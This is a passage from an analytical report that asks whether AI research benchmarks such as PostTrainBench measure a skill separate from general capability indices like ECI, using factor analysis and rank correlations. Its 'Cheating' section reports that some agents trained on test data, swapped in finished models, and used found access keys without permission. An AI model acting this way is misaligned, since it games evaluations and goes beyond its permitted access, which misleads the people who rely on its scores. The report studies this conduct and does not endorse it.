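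The structural test was also very hard to pass. Suppose the general factor accounts for half of the variance in all twelve benchmarks, and the four economic ones share all of their remaining variance. The second eigenvalue would still be only about 1.4, below the threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis could therefore miss a second factor even when four benchmarks share a great deal beyond general ability, so the negative result is weak evidence against an economic factor.

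The predictive test measures how well a model's other scores predict its score on a benchmark. To test GDPval, for example, Zhu left it out of the battery and split the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu extracted three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fitted a regression that predicts GDPval from them. Zhu then used the regression to predict GDPval for the fifth group, and repeated the procedure so that each group was predicted once. For comparison, a second regression used only each model's average over the eleven benchmarks. If that average contains all the information in the eleven scores that helps predict GDPval, the three factors should predict it no better.

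They did slightly better. Zhu measured the gain as

gain = mean squared error with the average − mean squared error with three factors

Across the four economic benchmarks, the simple average predicted about 77% of the variance in scores and the three factors predicted about 81%. The gain was 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.5.

The gain was largest for τ³-Banking, at 0.056, and the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. Keeping only one configuration of each model left 89 models and a gain of 0.038, so near-duplicates don't explain the gain. With five factors, the gain rose to 0.059.

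The result depends on the type of regression. Zhu's main figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting, and another linear method gave almost the same gain. Two methods based on decision trees instead gave losses of 0.23 and 0.18. These methods predicted the economic benchmarks less well even from the simple average, as one might expect with only 96 cases, so it is reasonable to trust the linear results more. But the plan had not specified a method, so the interval understates the uncertainty of the finding.

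Three factors also beat the average on the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048. Zhu concludes that the battery as a whole has more than one dimension, and that the economic benchmarks reflect this but do not form a factor of their own. Some of the gain may come from closely related benchmarks among the predictors. For instance, the harder command-line tasks were still used to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu notes that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

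### Applying both tests to research benchmarks

Zhu proposes the two tests as a routine check for any new benchmark, and research benchmarks should go through it too. This would require scores for the same models on the research benchmarks and on a broad battery, along with the models' release dates. The structural test removes the effect of date, fits factors that may correlate, and checks whether the research benchmarks load on a factor of their own. The predictive test holds out a research benchmark and compares predictions from the average with predictions from several factors.

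In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests measures an additional ability. One that passes only the predictive test reflects something beyond the general index but does not form a separate factor. One that passes neither measures only the general trend of progress.

The last of these conclusions could be badly wrong for research. If no other benchmark measured research skill, several factors would predict a research benchmark's scores no better than the average would. The benchmark would then fail the predictive test because it measured something new. Zhu recognises this problem and says that such a benchmark needs to be compared with something outside the battery.

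Another useful check is how much of the variance the predictions miss. If the average predicts 90% of the variance in a research benchmark, a separate skill can explain at most the remaining 10%. If it predicts only 50%, repeated runs of the same agents would show how much of the rest is noise, and a second research benchmark would show whether any of it reflects a skill that both benchmarks measure. This check would work even if a research factor were too small for parallel analysis to detect.

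Scores for that many models would be expensive to collect. One full evaluation on PostTrainBench, for example, can take 280 hours on an H100. Matching Zhu's 96 configurations could take almost 27,000 H100-hours, even without any repeated runs.

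## Why scores may rise together without one underlying ability

Two test scores can correlate because one skill produces both, or because something else affects both, as age did in Spearman's data. Among language models, release date, model size and shared base models can all affect many scores at once. Any of them could produce a strong general factor even if the skills were unrelated, and a research benchmark would probably load on that factor too.

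### Release date

Suppose a company has one team improving its models at mathematics and another improving them at legal questions, and both make steady progress. Each new model will beat the last in both subjects, so the two scores will correlate across models even if neither team's work helps the other's subject.

A partial correlation estimates how much of a correlation would remain among models with the same release date. For benchmarks A and B and date D, it is

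partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²) × (1 − r_BD²))

where r_AB is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r_AD and r_BD are their correlations with the date. Suppose the benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with the date. The date alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The partial correlation is therefore (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or only 0.28. The answer depends heavily on how closely the scores follow the date. If each benchmark correlated with it at 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.61, and at 0.90 it would be slightly negative.

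Zhu made this kind of adjustment to the twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first of three factors. Removing the effect of release date from every benchmark's scores lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This is a drop of 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, which includes zero. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported the result as a miss. The drop was 24.1 points when only one configuration of each model was included, and 16.5 points among the 58 configurations with known training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training).

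The first factor's share is an awkward measure of the effect of date adjustment because it shows how the common variance is divided among the three factors, not how much common variance is left. If the adjustment halved every correlation, the share would stay the same. In the sample of 58, removing the effects of both training compute and date produced a smaller drop in the share, of 9.3 points.

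Zhu's benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. If each benchmark followed the date as closely as the first factor does, controlling for date would lower that average to roughly 0.58. This rough calculation suggests that date explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained.

### Model size

Larger models do better on most tests, so a sample that mixes small and large models will show a general factor for that reason alone. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers 77 base models from 21 families (the different sizes of Llama 2, for example, form one family). Within each family, the main components of the benchmark scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

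Kearns tried to remove this effect from the 19 puzzle tasks. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, and then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

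Model size accounted for only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, and three-quarters of the average correlation remained after adjusting for size. These results support a weaker claim than Kearns's conclusion that the factor is a proxy for model size. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though, because two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Adjusting for a fuller measure might have removed more of the correlation.

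*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) attributed about 40% of the variance in scores on the same leaderboard to model size. It also measured how consistent the effect of size was across different kinds of models, where 1 means identical for all of them, and found 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor. Size therefore seems to act mainly on whatever the benchmarks have in common. The general factor may simply measure model size, or larger models may really have more general ability.

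### Shared base models

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, made by training those models further. For example, a weak base model might score 40 on each of two tests, and a strong one 70. Developers might then make fifty versions of each, with scores that vary around the base model's score with a standard deviation of 5, independently on the two tests. Within either family, the test scores would be uncorrelated, but across all hundred models they would correlate at 0.90, entirely because one base model is stronger on both tests.

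Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication. It makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the families with the most copies.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, separately analyzed families of models built on the same base model. They identified the base model for 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models. Across the whole leaderboard, the first principal component accounted for 76% of the variance in scores on six benchmarks. But only five of the eight largest families had roughly the same leading components. They could also predict missing scores for versions of Qwen2.5-14B more accurately from that family alone than from all the models together.

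Jin and colleagues then fitted a causal model for four of the base models, with three factors: general problem-solving influences instruction-following, and both influence mathematics. In this causal model, fine-tuning that improves problem-solving should also improve mathematics, but fine-tuning on mathematics need not improve problem-solving. So even among models with the same base, abilities are distinct but related.

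The direction of the causal arrows depends on assumptions, such as that the same causal structure holds for every base model, and Jin and colleagues did not train models to check it. The studies by Jin and colleagues, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used the same leaderboard, so they are not independent evidence. The leaderboard contains only open models and closed to new submissions in March 2025. These adjustments for model size are hard to repeat on frontier models because companies mostly do not publish how large those models are.

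### Real progress in the trend

Adjusting for date can also remove the ability researchers are trying to find. Zhu acknowledges that the date-related part of the scores "contains real progress", since newer models have better data, algorithms and post-training.

The earlier example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the two benchmarks share only one general ability, and each has a loading of 0.894 on it. This ability increases with each generation of models and correlates with release date at 0.95. The benchmarks will then correlate with each other at 0.894² = 0.80 and with release date at 0.894 × 0.95 = 0.85. These are the same figures as before, so the partial correlation is again 0.28, even though a single ability now accounts for the entire correlation between the benchmarks. Controlling for model size can cause the same problem. If larger models do better because they have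 more general ability, controlling for size also removes most of the variation in that ability.

Whether to use the raw or the adjusted correlation therefore depends on the purpose. The raw trend is more useful for predicting whether next year's more capable models will also be better at research, though that prediction depends on whether the trend's causes continue. For choosing between two models from the same month, the adjusted figures are more useful.

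Some of the trend may come from test questions leaking into the training data of later models rather than from progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) checked nine older benchmarks and found that six behaved differently for older and newer models, which is a sign of such leaks. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between models enough to more than halve some estimates of how fast quality-adjusted AI prices are falling. Claims that research skill rises in proportion to general capability depend on those distances, so leaked questions could distort those claims even when the ranking looks sound.

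### When a narrow range hides a real relation

Zhu recommends that buyers compare only models from the same period, which holds the trend fixed but can produce the opposite error. Models from the same few months often have similar general scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of its variables hardly varies. For instance, height helps in basketball, but it predicts success much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

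If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation in the narrow group is

narrow correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation in the full range and u is the narrow group's standard deviation on the general test divided by the full group's. With r = 0.80 and u = 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.32. The underlying relation is unchanged, but the scatter around it is now large compared with the differences between models.

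Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, reported correlations that may suffer from this problem. They tested whether a base model's scores on general tests predict how well its finished version works as an agent. The general tests included MMLU, short programming problems and school arithmetic. The agent tests covered fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks and customer service. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

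Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on arithmetic, while their SWE-bench scores ranged from about 20 to over 60. A two-point difference on MMLU is little help in telling which of two strong models is more capable. The result is therefore weak evidence that general ability predicts almost nothing about agentic ability, and perhaps little about research, which also takes many steps.

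Qin and colleagues also used a very small sample of at most twelve models, with gaps in the data because the scores came from companies' own reports. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation among fifteen models when the true value is near zero. With twelve models, the standard error is about 0.30. If the true correlation in such a narrow group were 0.32, about one sample in six would show a negative correlation by chance.

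The general scores also came from base models, while the agent scores came from post-trained models. A company that put a lot of work into agentic post-training could get a strong agent from an ordinary base model.

However, range restriction does not fully explain these data. Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent work into multiple-choice and text-completion questions that a base model can answer. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' SWE-bench scores, though this comparison left out at least four of the original models. The base models apparently differed in something useful for agents that MMLU did not detect.

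A selected sample can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared a test of competition mathematics with a test of reasoning about long stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the two correlated at about 0.50, and at 0.32 after controlling for model size. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Controlling for size barely changed that figure, so Sha and Zhao suspect that selection or differences in training style also played a part. Selection could produce a negative correlation if models become well known by excelling at one thing or another, because the well-known models that are weak at mathematics would then tend to be strong elsewhere.

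Unequal practice can hide a shared ability too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. After every model had practiced for each test, the rankings agreed much more closely. A model that is new to the format of a research benchmark might also score below its real ability, which would make research skill look more separate from general capability than it is.

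### One deep ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers therefore improve them all.

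AI systems have at different times shown narrow skill and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialized systems on many language tasks. Benchmark scores alone would look much the same whether they reflected many separate skills or one general ability.

Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is better evidence for the contingent world than the contrast between Claude and OpenAI's models. In a purely contingent world, every gain on every benchmark "must be paid for". But this evidence isn't decisive, because training in one field might carry over well to others. APTBench offers similar but tentative evidence. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B on its software questions, although the two models are close in size. Qin and colleagues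 attribute the gap to training data suited to agents, but Qwen3-4B may simply be the better model overall.

There is also evidence that abilities carry over between tasks. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never practiced. Models also build software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. One candidate for an underlying ability is reasoning coherently over long stretches of text, which would help with almost any long task. Epoch AI still treats the question as open.

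For research skill, the two worlds differ most clearly when a developer changes what it invests in.

| Change | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops investing in research skill but keeps improving other skills | Research scores keep rising with the general index | Research scores level off while the index rises |
| The developer starts investing in research skill | Other scores rise too, or the investment achieves little | Research scores rise and unrelated scores do not |

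Research ability could depend partly on general capability and partly on targeted investment, with the balance varying across the parts of research. Writing training code draws on the same skills as other programming, so it would probably keep improving even if a developer stopped investing in research ability. Fewer commercial tasks resemble choosing which experiment to run, so that skill may need its own investment.

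An intelligence explosion would still be possible in the contingent world, because developers could train research skill on its own. They have strong reasons to do so, and research scores could therefore follow the general index closely for years even then.

Scores may rise together because one general ability drives them, or because developers invest in many separate skills at the same time. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, since few developers are likely to stop investing in research skill and companies rarely disclose what they spend on each ability. Experiments that train a model only on research tasks avoid this difficulty because the researchers control the investment.

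## Machine-learning research benchmarks compared with general indices

Scores on tests of machine-learning research correlate closely with general capability when the models compared differ widely in strength. The correlation is much weaker among the strongest models, but there are too few of them to tell whether this reflects a distinct research skill, differences in software or chance.

### WeirdML's weight on the general component

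The most direct published evidence concerns WeirdML, because it is one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's principal component analysis. A model receives an unusual dataset and writes a short program that trains a predictive model on it. It then sees the program's output and accuracy on test data, and can revise the program, with five attempts in all. Its score is its best accuracy on each task, averaged over the tasks. On Epoch AI's fitted curve, a model with an ECI of 166 should score about 84%. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that ECI for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

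WeirdML has a weight of 0.26 on Epoch AI's first component, which represents general capability. The highest weight is 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so 39 equally weighted benchmarks would each have a weight of 1/√39, or about 0.16. Epoch AI left out benchmarks from before 2023, so it may have used fewer than 39. With 25, the equal weight would be 0.20, which is also below WeirdML's.

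A component weight is not a loading, though. It is how much a benchmark counts in the sum that makes up the component, not how closely the two correlate. For standardized scores,

loading = weight × √eigenvalue

The first component accounted for about half of the variance. If Epoch AI had used 39 standardized benchmarks, the component's eigenvalue would be 19.5, and WeirdML's loading (its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue) would be 0.26 × 4.42 = 1.15. A loading on standardized scores is a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so Epoch AI must have used fewer benchmarks or scores that were not standardized. With 20 standardized benchmarks, the loading would be 0.82. Without standardization, a benchmark can get a high weight just because its scores vary a lot.

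The weight therefore shows that WeirdML scores rise with general capability, but not how closely the two are related. WeirdML is also not among the seven benchmarks that make up most of the second component, which separates Claude from OpenAI's models. But WeirdML tests only small-scale engineering, so a model never has to manage a long project or decide how to use hours of computing time.

### What the longer tests measure

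In MLE-bench, an agent wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries to a Kaggle competition. The main score is the share of the 75 competitions in which it wins any medal. In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 17% of them. By early 2026 an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56%. The competitions and many winning solutions are public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

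METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a training script run faster or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large one. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. METR gave the same tasks to 61 human experts. In 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and about twice as high with 32 hours. These agents are now two years out of date, and AI companies have since run adapted versions of some of the tasks on their own models.

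METR's time horizon, given here for a 50% success rate, covers a wider set of tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, including those in RE-Bench. Epoch AI's rough rule is that the time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. By that rule, the time horizon should double every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate of about four months for 2024 and 2025. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which implies a doubling every ten months. However, any two series that rise steadily will fit a rule like this, whatever the cause.

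AIRS-Bench (2026), from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, takes 20 problems from recent machine-learning papers. An agent gets no starter code and tries to match the best published result for each. The agents in the original study beat that result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16.

PostTrainBench has the most useful data for this comparison because many recent models have taken it. To combine the seven target benchmarks, Rank and colleagues give each one a weight based on how much the companies' own post-training improved the same four small models:

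weight ∝ 1 / (score of official post-trained models − score of base models)

A target counts for more if official post-training achieved little on it. A point gained on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, counts three times as much as a point gained on function calling.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9, barely above the 7.5 of the untrained base models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2 in February 2026, and the best agent in Rank and colleagues' later conference version reached 27.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, has scored 36.2 with the company's own harness, and the *TrainExplorer* framework has reached 39.0 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The official post-trained versions of those base models average 51.1.

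### PostTrainBench and ECI

*TrainExplorer* lists PostTrainBench scores for nine models in general-purpose harnesses, and all nine also have ECI values. Gao and colleagues, who built the RSI-Dojo training tasks, give official leaderboard results for four of the nine. Three of the four match the scores in *TrainExplorer*. The fourth, for Claude Opus 4.8, is 32.9 in one list and 33.8 in the other, but the model ranks second with either score. The correlations below were calculated for this report from these and other published scores.

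| Model | ECI | ECI rank | PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 1 | 36.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 2 | 27.2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 3 | 32.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 | 32.0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 5 | 19.0 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 6 | 28.6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
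| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 | 22.0 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8 | 23.5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 | 31.7 | 4 | 5 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 62. For n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 62) / (9 × 80) = 0.48

Six of the nine models are within one place of their ECI rank. The other three account for nearly all of the disagreement. GLM-5.2 ranks much higher than it does on ECI, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rank much lower.

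A straight-line fit to the scores themselves gives a similar result. Each additional ECI point is associated with about 0.9 more points on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.4 is 9.2 points below the line and GLM-5.2 is 7.5 above it, while every other model is within 4.5 points. GPT-5.5 drops four places in rank but is only 2.9 points below the line.

An older and wider group of models gives a much stronger correlation. Fifteen of the models that Rank and colleagues tested have ECI values, ranging from 143.8 for Qwen3 Max to 156.5 for GPT-5.4. The rank correlation between ECI and PostTrainBench for these models is 0.90, using each model's native harness where there is a choice. Release date correlates at 0.53 with ECI and 0.48 with PostTrainBench in this group, and adjusting for it lowers the correlation only to 0.86.

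Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models. The eight models with the highest ECI also have the eight highest PostTrainBench scores. Among those eight, the correlation is only 0.52, similar to the 0.48 among the nine newer models. ECI is a good guide to which models can do post-training at all, but it doesn't reliably rank the leading ones.

The correlation is lower partly because the nine models span a narrower range of ability. Their ECI values have a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 4.5 for the fifteen. If the relation were the same in both groups, the usual formula for a restricted range would give a correlation of about 0.78 among the nine. With so few models, a true correlation of 0.78 would produce a correlation of 0.48 or lower in about one sample in ten. Chance alone could therefore explain the rest of the drop, though this is not very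 likely.

### How little a small sample can settle

The standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation r is to convert it to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetric:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.8 over ten models, z is 1.10 and the 95% margin is 1.96 / √7 = 0.74. The interval for z is 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.8 could therefore come from a research test that mostly measures something other than the general index does, or from one that almost duplicates it.

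The interval runs from −0.27 to 0.87 for the nine models and from 0.71 to 0.97 for the fifteen. These intervals are approximate for rank correlations, and they treat the models as independent, although several come from the same company.

The correlation of 0.48 across the nine models also depends heavily on individual models. Removing GLM-5.2 would raise it to 0.67, and adding a tenth model that ranked first on both measures would raise it to 0.62.

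The ECI ranks are uncertain too. GPT-5.4's 90% interval, 154.6 to 158.4, includes the central estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. ECI scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation, so the true correlation between general capability and post-training skill is probably stronger than the measured one.

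Fewer results can be compared for engineering. Chan and colleagues ran four models on MLE-bench in 2024 with the same harness. o1-preview (ECI 135.8) won medals in about 17% of competitions, GPT-4o (129.1) in 9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) in 8% and Llama 3.1 405B (129.0) in 3%. The medal and ECI rankings differ only in the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rank correlation is 0.80. But with four models, a single swap between neighbors is the smallest disagreement possible. The ECI values of the lower three models are also within about one point of each other, so their order means little.

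### Models from one company

The link looks tighter within one company's models. Six Claude models have PostTrainBench scores with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. In order of ECI, their scores are 9.9 (Sonnet 4.5), 17.1 (Opus 4.5), 16.4 (Sonnet 4.6), 23.2 (Opus 4.6), 28.6 (Opus 4.7) and 32.9 (Opus 4.8). Only one neighboring pair is out of order, which gives a correlation of 0.94. For five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Codex harness, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation is 0.70.

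These scores come from two versions of the benchmark, but the version probably matters little. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2 on the earlier version and 19.0 on the later one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6 and 22.0.

PostTrainBench scores also rise faster with ECI within a company than across companies. Claude models gained about 2.1 points on PostTrainBench for each ECI point from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's models gained about 1.9 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the nine models from different companies, the increase is 0.9 points per ECI point.

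Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires research skill to rise with general ability only within one type of system. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models fit that pattern so far. But each company's newer models are better at most things, and release date alone puts the Claude models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.83. The companies may also have trained the newer models specifically for research.

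### Harness and reasoning effort

The nine models ran in four different harnesses. OpenAI's models ran in Codex. The Claude models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 ran in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 ran in Cursor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in OpenCode. Some of the differences between companies may therefore be due to the harnesses.

The tools an agent uses can greatly affect its score. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 in OpenCode, the same as the untrained base models, but 33.4 with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent create training data. The higher score is less than three points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, although GLM-4.7 is 17 points lower on ECI. The two GLM-4.7 results come from different studies, so the setups may differ in other ways, but noise could not plausibly account for the 26-point difference.

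Gao and colleagues compare four models more fairly by running them in the same version of Codex. All four also used AutoTrainess, a set of instructions and tools that takes an agent through planning, data preparation, training and evaluation.

| Model | ECI | PostTrainBench in the same harness | Reasoning effort | Training attempts that improved the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 27.8 | Medium | 108 of 522 |
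| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 26.2 | Medium | 112 of 586 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 29.5 | Maximum | 57 of 140 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Not listed | 36.4 | Maximum | 98 of 202 |

GPT-5.4 scored about seven points higher than on the leaderboard, while GPT-5.5's score hardly changed, so the gap between them fell from 8.2 points to 1.6. Most of GPT-5.4's shortfall on the leaderboard may therefore reflect a poor way of working that some guidance can fix. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it still tended to do many small experiments, often on a few hundred examples, and to leave unchanged a setting that controls when the trained model stops writing.

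GLM-5.2 stayed ahead of both OpenAI models even when all three used the same harness. It also needed far fewer attempts, and 41% of them improved the result, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5. Of the models in these data, it is the most likely to be better at post-training than expected from its general ability.

However, the difference in reasoning effort could explain this. In tests by Rank and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 17.8 at high effort and 13.8 at medium. GLM-5.2 led GPT-5.5 by only 1.7 points, so higher effort could have put GPT-5.5 in front. Gao and colleagues also used a less powerful GPU than the official benchmark requires.

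Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, are more heavily optimized for benchmarks. If GLM-5.2 is overfitted to general benchmarks, ECI would overstate its general ability, and the gap between that ability and its post-training score would be even larger. Overfitting therefore would not explain GLM-5.2's result. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

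### Cheating

PostTrainBench agents have internet access and a clear target, which gives them opportunities to cheat. Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a company's finished model instead of training their own. Some also found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to create training data. A language model checks runs for training on test data and for substituted models, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

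This penalty makes the score depend on both research skill and willingness to follow the rules. For example, an agent whose honest runs average 25 would score about 23 if the judge flagged one run in ten. A company could raise its model's score by training the model not to cheat, without changing the model's ability to do research.

Cheating that the judge misses has the opposite effect if more capable models are also better at finding leaked answers or at hiding what they did. Research scores would then follow general capability more closely than research skill does.

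Some legitimate shortcuts cause a similar problem. The rules allow an agent to train the small model on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its 28 runs and GLM-5.2 in 2, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gao and colleagues note that this fairly simple strategy can raise scores, especially on health advice and creative writing, where good answers are hard to specify in other ways. Knowing when to use it is part of research skill, but one such habit can change a model's rank without showing much about its ability to solve new research problems.

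### Floors and ceilings

A test cannot separate models that all score near the bottom or all near the top. Three of the fifteen models in the older group (GLM-4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking) scored between 7.2 and 7.5 on PostTrainBench, no better than the untrained base models. The three may differ in research skill, but the test is too hard for their scores to show it.

Low scores on PostTrainBench also partly reflect formatting, because base models often fail to give answers in the required format. They score 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, without any training, raises their overall score from 7.5 to 18.1. Only six of the 22 agent setups that Rank and colleagues tested scored at least that high. Early gains may therefore mean that an agent has taught a model to format its answers, while later gains require better data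 and training methods. Because a ten-point rise represents different improvements at different points on the scale, it is a poor basis for claims about proportionality.

Function calling has the opposite problem, as there is little room left to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol trained the small models to an average of 94%, above the 85% of the official versions. Yet function calling also has the widest spread of scores of any target. Kimi K3 had the best results of the nine models on both mathematics targets and on creative writing, but reached only 10% on function calling. If it had matched Claude Opus 4.7's 77% there, its overall score would have been about 37, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out function calling lowers the correlation between PostTrainBench and ECI from 0.48 to about 0.3.

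METR's time-horizon measure is approaching a ceiling because few of its tasks take people more than a day. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. An interval this wide would make it hard to tell whether a model was above or below the level expected from its ECI.

A high rank on a general index also doesn't show that a model is good enough to do a researcher's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, so they cover only a small part of what machine-learning researchers do.

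### Whether research tests agree with each other

MLE-bench, RE-Bench, AIRS-Bench and PostTrainBench would be the natural tests to compare when looking for a separable research factor, but their published results mostly come from different models in different harnesses. METR's time horizon and RE-Bench share tasks, so their results would agree to some extent in any case.

PostTrainBench's seven targets are a partial substitute. Training a model to solve mathematics problems and training it to give health advice require different data, but both depend on skill at post-training. If one general factor explained all of the correlation between scores on two targets, that correlation should be close to the product of the two targets' correlations with ECI.

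| Group | Average correlation of a target with ECI | Average correlation between targets | Average predicted from ECI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen older models | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Nine newer models | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Among the fifteen older models, the targets agree more than ECI predicts by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Among the nine newer models, the difference is much larger, at about 0.31. For example, models that are good at training for creative writing also tend to be good at training for school arithmetic, with a correlation of 0.93. Neither result correlates with ECI at more than 0.2.

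A separable post-training skill would produce this pattern, which is the strongest sign of such a skill in these benchmark data. But each model used the same harness and reasoning effort for all seven targets. A good harness would raise all seven scores together and create the same surplus even if the models themselves did not differ. Function calling also doesn't fit the pattern, since its correlation with four of the other six targets is negative or zero.

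A surplus could also come from software engineering skill, which affects every target because the agent has to write working code. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and a model can score differently on the two. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If PostTrainBench scores closely followed the software engineering index, the skill that ECI misses would be ordinary programming rather than anything specific to research.

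A proper test would run the same models on at least two research benchmarks, with the same harness and effort level. About 31 models would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9. At the prices Rank and colleagues give, running all 31 models once on PostTrainBench alone would cost up to about $26,000 in GPU time, plus fees for using the models.

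## Tests of research judgement

An agent's score on PostTrainBench depends on how well it writes code and how well it decides what to try. Researchers often call the second skill research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Most tests so far measure tactical taste, because it is easier to check which of two methods worked than which problem was worth solving.

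### Choosing the better of two ideas

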